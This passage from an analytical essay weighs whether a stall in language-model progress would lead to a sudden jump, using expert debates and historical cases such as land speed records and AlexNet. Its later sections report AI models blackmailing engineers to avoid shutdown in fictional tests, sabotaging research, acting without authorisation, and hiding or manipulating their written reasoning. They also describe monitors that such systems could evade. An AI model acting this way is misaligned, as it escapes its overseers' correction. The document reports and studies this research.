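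Go may also be a poor guide. The game has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Running a company or a scientific experiment gives much slower and less certain feedback, so progress in such fields could take longer than in Go. However, Greenblatt notes that people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Extrapolating this relationship gives roughly three to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, though he gives this estimate limited weight. If a brain-like method gained five standard deviations per tenfold increase, 13 times as much compute would cover the whole gap.

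### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes agrees that weaker versions will come first, but he expects them to exist only as small demonstrations in research papers. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years counts from the point when the method can do impressive things that language models can't, and he thinks researchers will be nearly finished by then.

This answer makes the claim harder to refute, because a method that works badly for ten years counts as not yet impressive. It also doesn't resolve a commenter's question about why most of the work should come before the threshold, when there could just as well be a lot on both sides. Byrnes relies on AlphaZero and on his belief in a simple core, but neither shows at what point the new method would overtake language models.

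He also doubts that imitation would help. He suggests that automatically repeating whatever she heard would hinder a student's understanding. A mixed system might therefore be no better than a language model, and his estimate would not apply to it. Greenblatt replied that developers need not copy the human brain exactly. They only have to find some way to use the data, and people already learn a good deal from one another. The question remains unsettled because nobody has a brain-like system to test it with.

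Greenblatt pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes compared today's language models to the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which replaced them. Greenblatt accepted this as an imperfect analogy but said it fits his own view better. It implies that language models would first automate a large part of human work, and that a new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two with vast computing power, rather than in the hands of a small team with a few chips.

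Byrnes gave a fuller answer on efficiency in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He thinks machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. He contrasts this with the view that there are always many more improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together make a method orders of magnitude more efficient. If Byrnes is right, an early version of the new method could not remain 1,000 times less efficient than the brain for long.

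Byrnes looked to language models for evidence. He estimates that, excluding the transformer itself and the correct settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the remaining gain came from better data and from adapting software to particular chips. For example, nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that of this roughly 600-fold reduction, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software adapted to the chips 2.5, and better data 8.

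He acknowledges that this breakdown is a guess and describes himself as far from an expert on the subject. Still, it weakens the assumption that a new method must go through a long series of gradual improvements. But even a fivefold or tenfold gain over several years would matter if the first version needed one of the world's largest clusters. Byrnes's position depends on the new method needing little data and computing power, so that researchers can test ideas quickly. If it needs a lot of either, Greenblatt's obstacle applies again.

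### Christiano's older case for gradual change

The dispute continues an earlier one between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden scenario. Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year. One argument for a sudden jump is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a short period of evolution. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected either species for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more steadily.

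In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that earlier versions usually exist but denied that they must have a large effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The first nuclear reactor was of little use an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, although it was almost able to do so. An AI with 95% of the necessary technology might likewise have much less than 10% of the impact of a complete one.

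Greenblatt says that many of Christiano's points also apply to methods other than language models, and his own reply builds on them. Byrnes, however, associates Christiano with the view that researchers quickly approach the best possible efficiency, and uses that view to argue for a sudden takeoff. So the principle that machine learning soon uses up its easy gains doesn't favour either side by itself. It implies gradual change if many people are already working on a method, but sudden change if a completely new one appears.

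### Alexander's expectation of no jump

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander predicts that companies will spend a few months trying existing proposals and then progress at the old rate. He bases this on his view that a new paradigm has typically allowed scaling to continue after more computing power stopped improving the old one's results. Companies have no reason to risk a switch while language models still improve with scale. When they do switch, the new paradigm begins roughly where the old one ended.

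The claim that progress would then continue at the same rate is harder to justify. If the data centres already exist, as Alexander points out, companies could skip years of construction, and progress might be faster than before. The old rate would return only if each further improvement required as much additional hardware and research with the new method as it did with the old one. This is possible, but Alexander gives no particular reason to expect it.

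The guess of a few months of confusion may also be too short, because it assumes that at least one of the existing proposals will work at scale. Byrnes points out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex and have not succeeded. If the missing idea is as hard to find as he believes, having many proposals would not help much.

### Where the predictions differ

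| | Before the new method overtakes language models | Hardware it first needs to match top experts | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Obscure research with at most a few niche uses | A gaming card, or about ten high-end chips | Superintelligence within 0–2 years |
| Greenblatt | Weaker versions, some combined with language models, already do valuable work | Probably one of the largest clusters | Superintelligence within months to a few years |
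| Alexander | A few months in which companies test proposals they already have | The clusters that companies already use | The same rate as before the wall |

The three also differ on how much a stall matters. The jump Byrnes describes comes from the efficiency of the new method and would happen even if no chips had accumulated. Spare chips would mainly allow more copies of the finished system, or faster ones. His argument therefore supports the idea that a sudden jump may come late, but it gives little support to the claim that a stall causes it, because the same discovery could arrive while language models were still improving.

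An overhang matters much more if Greenblatt is right about the hardware. The early, inefficient version he describes needs a great deal of computing power, and he notes that developers could scale it up fairly quickly if the data centres built for language models were still available. A technical plateau that left them in place would then shorten the time between the first useful version and superintelligence. This is closest to the mechanism in premise 4. If Alexander is right, the same data centres only prevent a long interruption.

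### Evidence from 2026

Nobody has yet built the kind of system Byrnes describes, so the events of 2026 cannot show how fast it would improve. They are mainly evidence about whether language models will need a successor.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from Greenblatt's earlier estimate of about 15%. Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but by the spring he expected it to be faster. Using software that coordinated several copies of a model, he had AI systems complete what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two large programming projects. If language models automate AI research before progress stalls, they may prevent the stall or find the next paradigm themselves.

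The same experiments gave some support to Byrnes's view. On a research problem that people had already worked on thoroughly, the AI made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. Greenblatt attributes the limited progress to a lack of good ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue. The AI spent most of its time on small adjustments. Newer models are better at choosing experiments, so this result is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

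Byrnes had not changed his mind by the summer. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he wrote that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever", though he admitted that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions about particular tasks. Commenters on his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* disputed a related limit. One pointed to several promising results on language models that keep learning, including a method for fast updates that the company Sakana published in February.

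Byrnes argued that mathematicians could quickly understand a recent AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points, because it used ideas they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in runs of 72 hours. The unit distance result makes Byrnes's doubts about what language models could contribute to a new paradigm somewhat less convincing, though it does not show that they can build a whole new field of mathematics.

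Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids comparable to programming software. METR estimates that AI's help explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that language models already contribute much more. Byrnes said in 2025 that it would hardly matter to him whether people or language models discovered the new paradigm, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But it matters for the argument about a stall, because capable AI researchers would shorten the search for a new paradigm and leave less time for chips to accumulate.

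The closest recent parallel to Alexander's scenario is the switch to reasoning models in 2024, when companies turned to a method they had already begun to develop. Progress continued without a long interruption, as Alexander would expect, but time horizons then grew about twice as fast as before. Because reasoning models still used the transformer and imitation learning, the switch is better evidence about methods similar to language models than about the very different method Byrnes has in mind.

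## Stalls and recoveries in other technologies and in earlier AI

Byrnes, Greenblatt and Alexander make predictions about a method that nobody has built. Other technologies have stalled and recovered, and their histories give some idea of how often a jump follows a stall.

### Heninger's search for an overhang

In a study for AI Impacts, Heninger asked whether any technology had behaved the way some people fear AI would after a temporary ban. The important input for AI is chips, and the equivalent for fast cars might be engines.

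Heninger used the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and 21 case studies of possible sudden progress compiled by AI Impacts. Most of the database's 135 entries give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time, and most of the case studies track the best performance achieved to date. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend line. Where he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

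He found no good example. Only one technology grew faster after a pause with an outside cause, and it only partly matched the pattern. Many others resumed growing at a similar or slower rate. Sudden advances were uncommon, and they more often followed accelerating growth than a pause.

### Land speed records

The partial match is the land speed record, the highest average speed of a vehicle over a measured mile or kilometre. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to military work. The record rose in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service.

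The land speed record had stood for 16 years when Craig Breedlove broke it in 1963, driving a jet car at more than 407 mph, according to Michigan Public (2024). Rivals reached 413 and then 434 mph the next year. Frankel points out in *Race to 400mph* that drivers had needed 36 years to get from 200 to 400 mph, and that Breedlove added another 200 mph in two years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* gives a rate of progress of 1.8 mph a year just before this burst and 164 mph a year during it. The record still did not quite return to its 1920–1940 trend line, and another pause followed.

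The war explains only part of the delay, since it had been over for 18 years when Breedlove set his record. For much of that time, wheel-driven cars were improving very little, so the case is partly a technical plateau that a new kind of engine ended. The sport's rules may also have discouraged jet cars, which the governing bodies did not agree to recognise until December 1964. Heninger adds that the record had little economic or military value. If it had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier, and progress would have been smoother.

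### Prohibition, nuclear power and the interwar navy

The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, while producers in other countries could keep improving their methods. If an overhang had built up during the ban, alcohol should have become much cheaper soon after it ended. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sharp fall in price. This evidence is weak because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend, and because brewing was an old industry with no rapid progress to catch up on.

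Governments have never fully lifted the restrictions on nuclear power, so Heninger uses it only to examine what people expect would happen if they were lifted. American reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of lighter regulation think costs could fall tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Extending the old trend to the present would imply a millionfold fall, which nobody predicts. That trend line is based on only four years of data, and Heninger accepts that it would probably not have continued anyway. One reader of his study saw nuclear power as an example of an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that companies have mostly not built. That reader expected growth after deregulation to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, with some catch-up later.

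Another reader suggested the US Navy as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until 1936, while naval aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, the American carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers to 61.2, with each small carrier counted as 30% of a large one.

Heninger found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. A writer on naval history then convinced him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support ships and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. A navy's size also depends mainly on how much a government decides to spend, and the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan with or without a treaty. The case may be more useful as a warning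 about evasion, since Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships and Japan left the treaty.

### Why outside pauses rarely lead to catch-up

Heninger's main explanation is that temporary bans seldom end completely. The political coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the banned industry has lost money and influence. When scientists lifted their 1974 ban on recombinant DNA experiments, they replaced it with strict guidelines, and regulation is still tighter than it was before the ban. The inputs a technology depends on may also improve more slowly during a ban, as chips might if AI development paused. Racing cars, by contrast, use almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers could ignore a pause in record attempts.

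He concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all. He still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

But if outside pauses rarely end completely, few technologies have had a chance to show catch-up growth, and the lack of examples proves less. If only five had the chance, there would be a 5% probability that none caught up even if 45% of technologies normally did (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). One reader also pointed out that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

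### Optical fibre and particle accelerators

The graph for optical fibre best fits Heninger's pattern, but he excluded it because the obstacle was technical. Engineers measure a fibre system's performance by multiplying its data rate by the distance a signal can travel before it needs to be regenerated. This product roughly doubled every year from 1975 to 2000. Each generation of the technology improved quickly and then levelled off, in an S-shaped curve.

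Most new generations of fibre-optic systems needed one major change, but the fourth needed three, so it came later than the trend implied. Its systems could amplify light without first converting it to an electrical signal, and could send many signals through one fibre at different wavelengths. If a technology that normally doubled its performance every year stalled for three years, it would fall eightfold behind its trend and would have to improve 16-fold in the fourth year to catch up. After fibre caught up, it followed the old trend for at least another decade.

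Particle accelerators, which physicists use to study high-energy collisions, have gone through three such S-curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Palmer's *High Energy Colliders* found that accelerator energy rose more than 33-fold per decade for six decades, and attributed a factor of a million of that increase to new ideas. According to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), concepts such as colliding two beams contributed as much as new technologies such as superconducting magnets. Despite these changes, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) found no advance that put accelerators more than ten years ahead of their long-term trend.

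The latest S-curve in particle colliders has no successor yet. Shiltsev wrote in *High energy particle colliders* (2012) that progress had slowed greatly and that the next breakthroughs would require a change of paradigm. Researchers had ideas for one, including accelerating particles in plasma and in crystals. In 2022, *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* still described a noticeable slowdown over the previous couple of decades. A plateau can therefore last a long time even when researchers are working on promising alternatives.

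In both technologies, growth sped up because engineers had found better designs. This supports the claim that a new paradigm can end a plateau with a burst of progress. It is much weaker evidence that the burst is larger when resources have built up during the plateau, because there is little sign that unused resources drove either recovery.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measured how far ahead of their expected dates sudden advances came. It calls such an advance a discontinuity and gives its size in years:

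size = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

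AI Impacts studied 38 technological trends and found that 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had about one such discontinuity per thousand years. AI Impacts chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats these results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate sample in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. On the post's assumption that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, the share would be 8%.

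These figures are hardly evidence against a catch-up jump in AI, because AI Impacts counts only progress that goes beyond the old trend. In the stalled history imagined earlier, AI makes no progress for seven years and then gains eight years' worth in one. Eight years have passed since the last advance, so the formula gives a discontinuity of zero (8 ÷ 1 − 8). For the same reason, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in optical fibre, despite the plateau and the rapid recovery.

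Some new approaches did go far beyond the old trend, as happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts that physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the following year. AI Impacts counts this second discovery as a 140-year discontinuity. The yearly rise in the record also increased, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. The case suggests that a new approach can raise the rate of progress well above the old one, even when experts believed they were near a limit.

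The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different kind of jump. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft became faster every few years, but the transatlantic speed record was unaffected until one could fly far enough to cross. The modified bomber that did so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Byrnes expects a new AI method to overtake language models in a similar way. But people who followed aviation could see aircraft improving before the crossing. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile, which someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted.

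Jumps worth less than ten years of earlier progress may matter more for AI, because a few years of progress in a few months could be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 rise in computer chess ratings worth a little over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the jump to 2008 and estimates it at four years. At that time, a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took first place, and the Swedish association that compiled the ratings began testing some programs on much faster computers. The average program on its list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the jump on that list exceeded the jump on others. So part of the jump was a small overhang that the testers had created by keeping their old computers for years. Players who upgraded their computers more often would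 have seen a more gradual improvement.

### Neural networks in 2012

The best-known jump in AI came in an image recognition contest called ImageNet. Contestants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with AlexNet, a neural network with many layers.

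The winning error rates in the table come from the organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), except those for 2015 and 2017, which come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained person gets about 5% of the images wrong.

| Year | Lowest top-5 error | Reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
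| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 37% in two years |

The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so AlexNet was far ahead of its rivals. The size of the jump depends on the measure of progress. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet reduced it by another 9.4. At the earlier rate, that is 3.9 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of about three years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives a discontinuity of four years if progress means a constant percentage reduction in error, and six if it means a steady rise in one divided by the error. None of these figures is reliable, because the earlier trend consists of only two contests.

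After AlexNet, the error kept falling by between 29% and 47% a year until 2015, so the new approach brought several years of faster progress.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they trained AlexNet in five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a type made for video games. They wrote that networks of this kind had previously required too much computation to use on a large scale with high-resolution images, and they expected better results simply from faster chips and larger datasets. Gamers had paid for the development of graphics cards for years, so computing power had accumulated without any help from AI. This makes 2012 the closest parallel in AI's history to the fourth premise, in which a neglected approach suddenly makes use of hardware that already exists.

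The result depended on data and training techniques as well as computing power. Labelled collections of millions of images had only recently become available, and without them the network would probably have done much worse, even with the graphics cards. The team also used newer training techniques, including one that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it does not merely memorise its examples.

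AI as a whole did not jump in 2012 either. Specialists could see deep learning spread from one field to another over several years, although most ImageNet contestants switched to it only after AlexNet had won. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes a 2011 contest in which neural networks trained on graphics cards misread 0.56% of traffic signs, half the error rate of human subjects and a sixth that of the best program without a neural network. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), speech recognition researchers realised some time between 2009 and early 2012 that deep learning could bring major breakthroughs in their field. Some neural networks had been at least as large as AlexNet since the early 2000s. Chess ratings continued to rise steadily.

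### How well the comparisons fit AI

In the other cases too, the size of a jump depends on how it is measured. The land speed record had no discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against a single straight trend, but it had four, of 12 to 25 years, when the record was split into several trends. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships normally grew at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating. AI forecasters face the same difficulty because a jump in test scores may be larger or smaller than the jump in what systems can do in practice.

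Heninger's data may also miss some jumps. The Performance Curve Database mostly records average costs, which can fall gradually even when the best new product is far ahead of the others, because older products stay on sale. The danger from AI depends more on the most capable system than on the average one, so the records in the 21 case studies are a better match, but there are far fewer of them.

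More fundamentally, none of these technologies could do research. Even with computers, which help engineers design new chips, people have still done most of the thinking. An AI system built on a new paradigm might improve its own successors, and progress could then be faster than anything in the historical record.

In its discussion of AI with general human abilities, AI Impacts was not persuaded that a feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research, would cause a jump. It argued that feedback loops are common but rarely become fast and powerful enough to dominate events, and that a convincing case would need either a strong reason to expect an exceptional loop or a model based on measurements. METR's findings at Anthropic now provide some of that evidence, since METR guesses that AI's help caused most of the recent acceleration. If language models stalled anyway, that would show their help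 with research was not enough to sustain progress, at least within the old paradigm. A new paradigm could restart the loop, but the examples of racing cars and optical fibre do not show how fast it would then run.

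## Whether a late jump would be harder to control

The argument's fifth premise, that a jump after a stall would be harder to control, rests on four possible dangers. People might have less time to study systems close to the dangerous level, or more developers might be able to build them. Safety methods designed for language models might fail on a successor, and governments and the public might no longer believe warnings. The extra years that a stall could provide count against the premise.

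### Less time with nearly dangerous systems

Many safety problems appear only in capable systems, so researchers can't solve them far in advance. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that progress on alignment, the effort to make AI try to do the right thing by human standards, has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, researchers couldn't monitor an AI by reading its reasoning until companies built models that reason in writing.

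Repairs also take time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic. In fictional tests, the company's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic changed its training and reports much better behaviour since Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In the stalled history imagined earlier, AI went from matching human researchers to superintelligence in three months, so a six-month repair would have come too late. A two-year takeoff would have left time for four such repairs in a row.

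AI could speed up safety research too. If it made all research eight times as fast, three months would produce as much as two years did before. But people would have to trust the systems doing that research, and governments would still draft laws and negotiate treaties at roughly their usual pace.

### OpenAI's "safest quadrant"

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the value of this late period to defend an early arrival of AGI (AI with general human abilities). He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AGI could come soon or late, with a slow or a fast takeoff, and that many people at OpenAI thought soon with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. He argued that if AGI came soon, developers could coordinate more easily, and a slow takeoff would be more likely because the overhang in computing power would be smaller. A slow takeoff would give people more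 time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum essay from the same year, set out the case in more detail without fully endorsing it. According to the essay, a late arrival with a slow takeoff would be better still, since people would have just as much time during takeoff and more before it, but this combination is less likely. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, most acknowledged the risks, and their need for vast computing power made them easy to identify. Later there might be more companies, some less cautious, and a new chip technology or the end of a ban could suddenly increase the computing power available. On this reasoning, a leading company might do well to use up spare computing power as it went along, even if AGI then came sooner.

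Readers objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. One reader compared two possible worlds. If alignment is very hard and the technology allows a sudden takeoff, humanity's chance of survival might be 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. If alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter, hurrying might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption, which the critics doubt, that hurrying makes survival ten times as likely in the easier world.

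Another objection was that heavy spending still leaves an overhang if companies can spend much more. Suppose no company can afford a training run over $100 billion. If a $1 billion run produces the first human-level AI, its developer can still scale up 100-fold. If it takes a $50 billion run, the developer can only double its spending. An early arrival could therefore leave more unused capacity than a late one. Defenders of OpenAI's view answered that after a ten-year delay, superintelligence might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both points can be true, because the objection is about how far spending can still rise and the answer is about how much chips and software improve during a delay.

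Events since 2023 support the objection. After years of record spending, OpenAI was still using only a small share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. AI companies' orders have also encouraged chipmakers to produce more chips, which adds to the stock that a later developer could use.

OpenAI's leaders now put more emphasis on slowing AI development. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supported an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when needed. It also predicted that AI might do a significant part of the company's research by March 2028. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum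 speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had agreed on safety standards.

Pachocki's essay doesn't mention an overhang. It is compatible with the 2023 view that time close to superintelligence is especially valuable, but he wants to gain that time by slowing down near the end, while the 2023 argument favoured starting early.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate one. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) backs a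 lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, as soon as possible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that both companies have paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping.

### More developers

*AI Summer Harvest*, a 2023 post, proposed that society enjoy the benefits of existing AI before building anything more powerful. One commenter replied that a freeze could create a hardware overhang. Only a handful of companies could afford to train the strongest systems at the time, but hundreds or thousands of organisations might be able to after a freeze.

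After a five-year stall with flat spending, a training run that once cost $1 billion would cost about $140 million because of better chips alone. If software also became about 320 times more efficient, the run would cost about $430,000, which thousands of companies could pay.

But that run would only reproduce a system from before the stall. The danger depends on how much computing power the new method needs. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card will be enough, a great many people could copy the method once its details leaked, and governments would struggle even to find them. If Greenblatt is right that an early version will need one of the largest clusters, the first developers would probably be the same few companies as before. Others could follow as the method came to need less computing power.

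A sudden jump could even reduce the number of developers for a while, because a company that found a new method and kept it secret might get far ahead of everyone else. The essay on short timelines concedes that gradual progress spreads powerful models more widely than a sudden lead by one company would. So a stall increases the number of developers only if the new method is cheap and knowledge of it spreads quickly. A single developer is easier to regulate than a thousand, but it could also gain enormous power.

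Some of the advantages of an early arrival have already disappeared. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* puts open models, which anyone can download, a few months to perhaps a year behind the best ones, citing those from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A stall would let such followers catch up with the leaders. On the other hand, one reader of the 2023 essay noted that chipmaking relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow everyone down. A stall would give governments time to agree on controls on that supply chain, though these would have little effect on the chips people already owned.

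### Whether safety methods would transfer

The commenter who warned about a freeze also thought that the shift to deep learning had made most earlier alignment research useless, and that some of that research had done harm by teaching researchers the wrong concepts. Freezing the present paradigm would produce more research on language models, which might be of little help with a different kind of AI. Others thought it was too early to discard the old work. One compared a delay to learning to train puppies before trying to train wolves, and said that few of the lessons might carry over but people would regret not having learned the ones that did.

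Work at Anthropic shows how far alignment training can carry over within a paradigm. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in fictional dilemmas where the models could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

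The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, quite different from the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests, and the model also behaved better in a broader audit. Training on test-like dilemmas can be risky because it may hide a problem without fixing it.

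All of these experiments used Claude models, and the successful methods rely on what a language model has learned from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations a model tends to fall back on expectations about AIs that it learned from its original training text, including science fiction. They changed those expectations with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents about different principles. A system that learned only from its own experience, as AlphaZero did, would have no expectations from human writing for these methods to change.

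The essay on short timelines quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike on this difference. A few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would have learned little about human values. Language models learn a lot from text about what people want. A new paradigm that didn't learn from text would lose this advantage.

Current methods have limits even on language models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a complete explanation of how models work internally, but it now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic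 Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable too. Pachocki explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating what they do write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Uninterrupted progress with language models could therefore make this method obsolete even without a new paradigm.

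The table gives a rough judgement of how well the main methods would survive.

| Method | What it depends on | Use after a change of paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Training on documents and stories about good behaviour | A system that learns from human text | None if the new system doesn't learn from text |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in words | None if the system reasons in another form |
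| Monitoring internal activity | A neural network whose activity people can interpret | Possible on another neural network, after new research |
| Rewarding good behaviour | Learning from rewards, and a reliable judge | Possible if the new system learns from rewards |
| Behavioural tests, isolated test environments and access controls | People's ability to observe and limit what the system does | Mostly unchanged, but a more capable system may evade them |
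| Audits, reporting laws and chip controls | Developers and data centres that governments can identify | Good unless the method needs very little hardware |

The worst losses would come from a system that neither learns from text nor reasons in words. But a new paradigm of this kind would cause the same losses if it arrived next year, without a stall. A stall makes matters worse only if researchers spend the extra years on methods that won't transfer to it, and they could spend some of that time on methods that would.

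### Whether people would still believe the warnings

If progress stalled for years, people who had warned about superintelligence might seem to have raised a false alarm. According to the essay on an AI bubble, a crash would severely damage their credibility, because companies such as OpenAI have used the dangers of AGI to impress investors. People would dismiss talk of those dangers as advertising, funders and journalists would lose interest, and fewer talented young people would join the field.

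In a stall, safety research could lose its funding at the same time as its credibility. Many of its donors have wealth that rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Those companies also employ many of the leading safety researchers, and a company short of money might lay them off before the people who keep its products running.

This danger is greatest in an AI winter. In a technical plateau, hundreds of millions of people would keep using language models, so failures such as deception would remain visible. The bubble essay recommends that safety researchers point to these failures as small examples of the larger problem and work more closely with people who study AI's present harms. After an imposed pause, governments would at least have accepted the warnings once, but support for the pause might fade if nothing dramatic happened during it.

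Laws may last longer than the beliefs that led to them. Heninger found that even temporary bans rarely end completely. If governments created competent regulators before a stall, those regulators might still exist when progress resumed, even if most politicians had lost interest.

### What the extra years could provide

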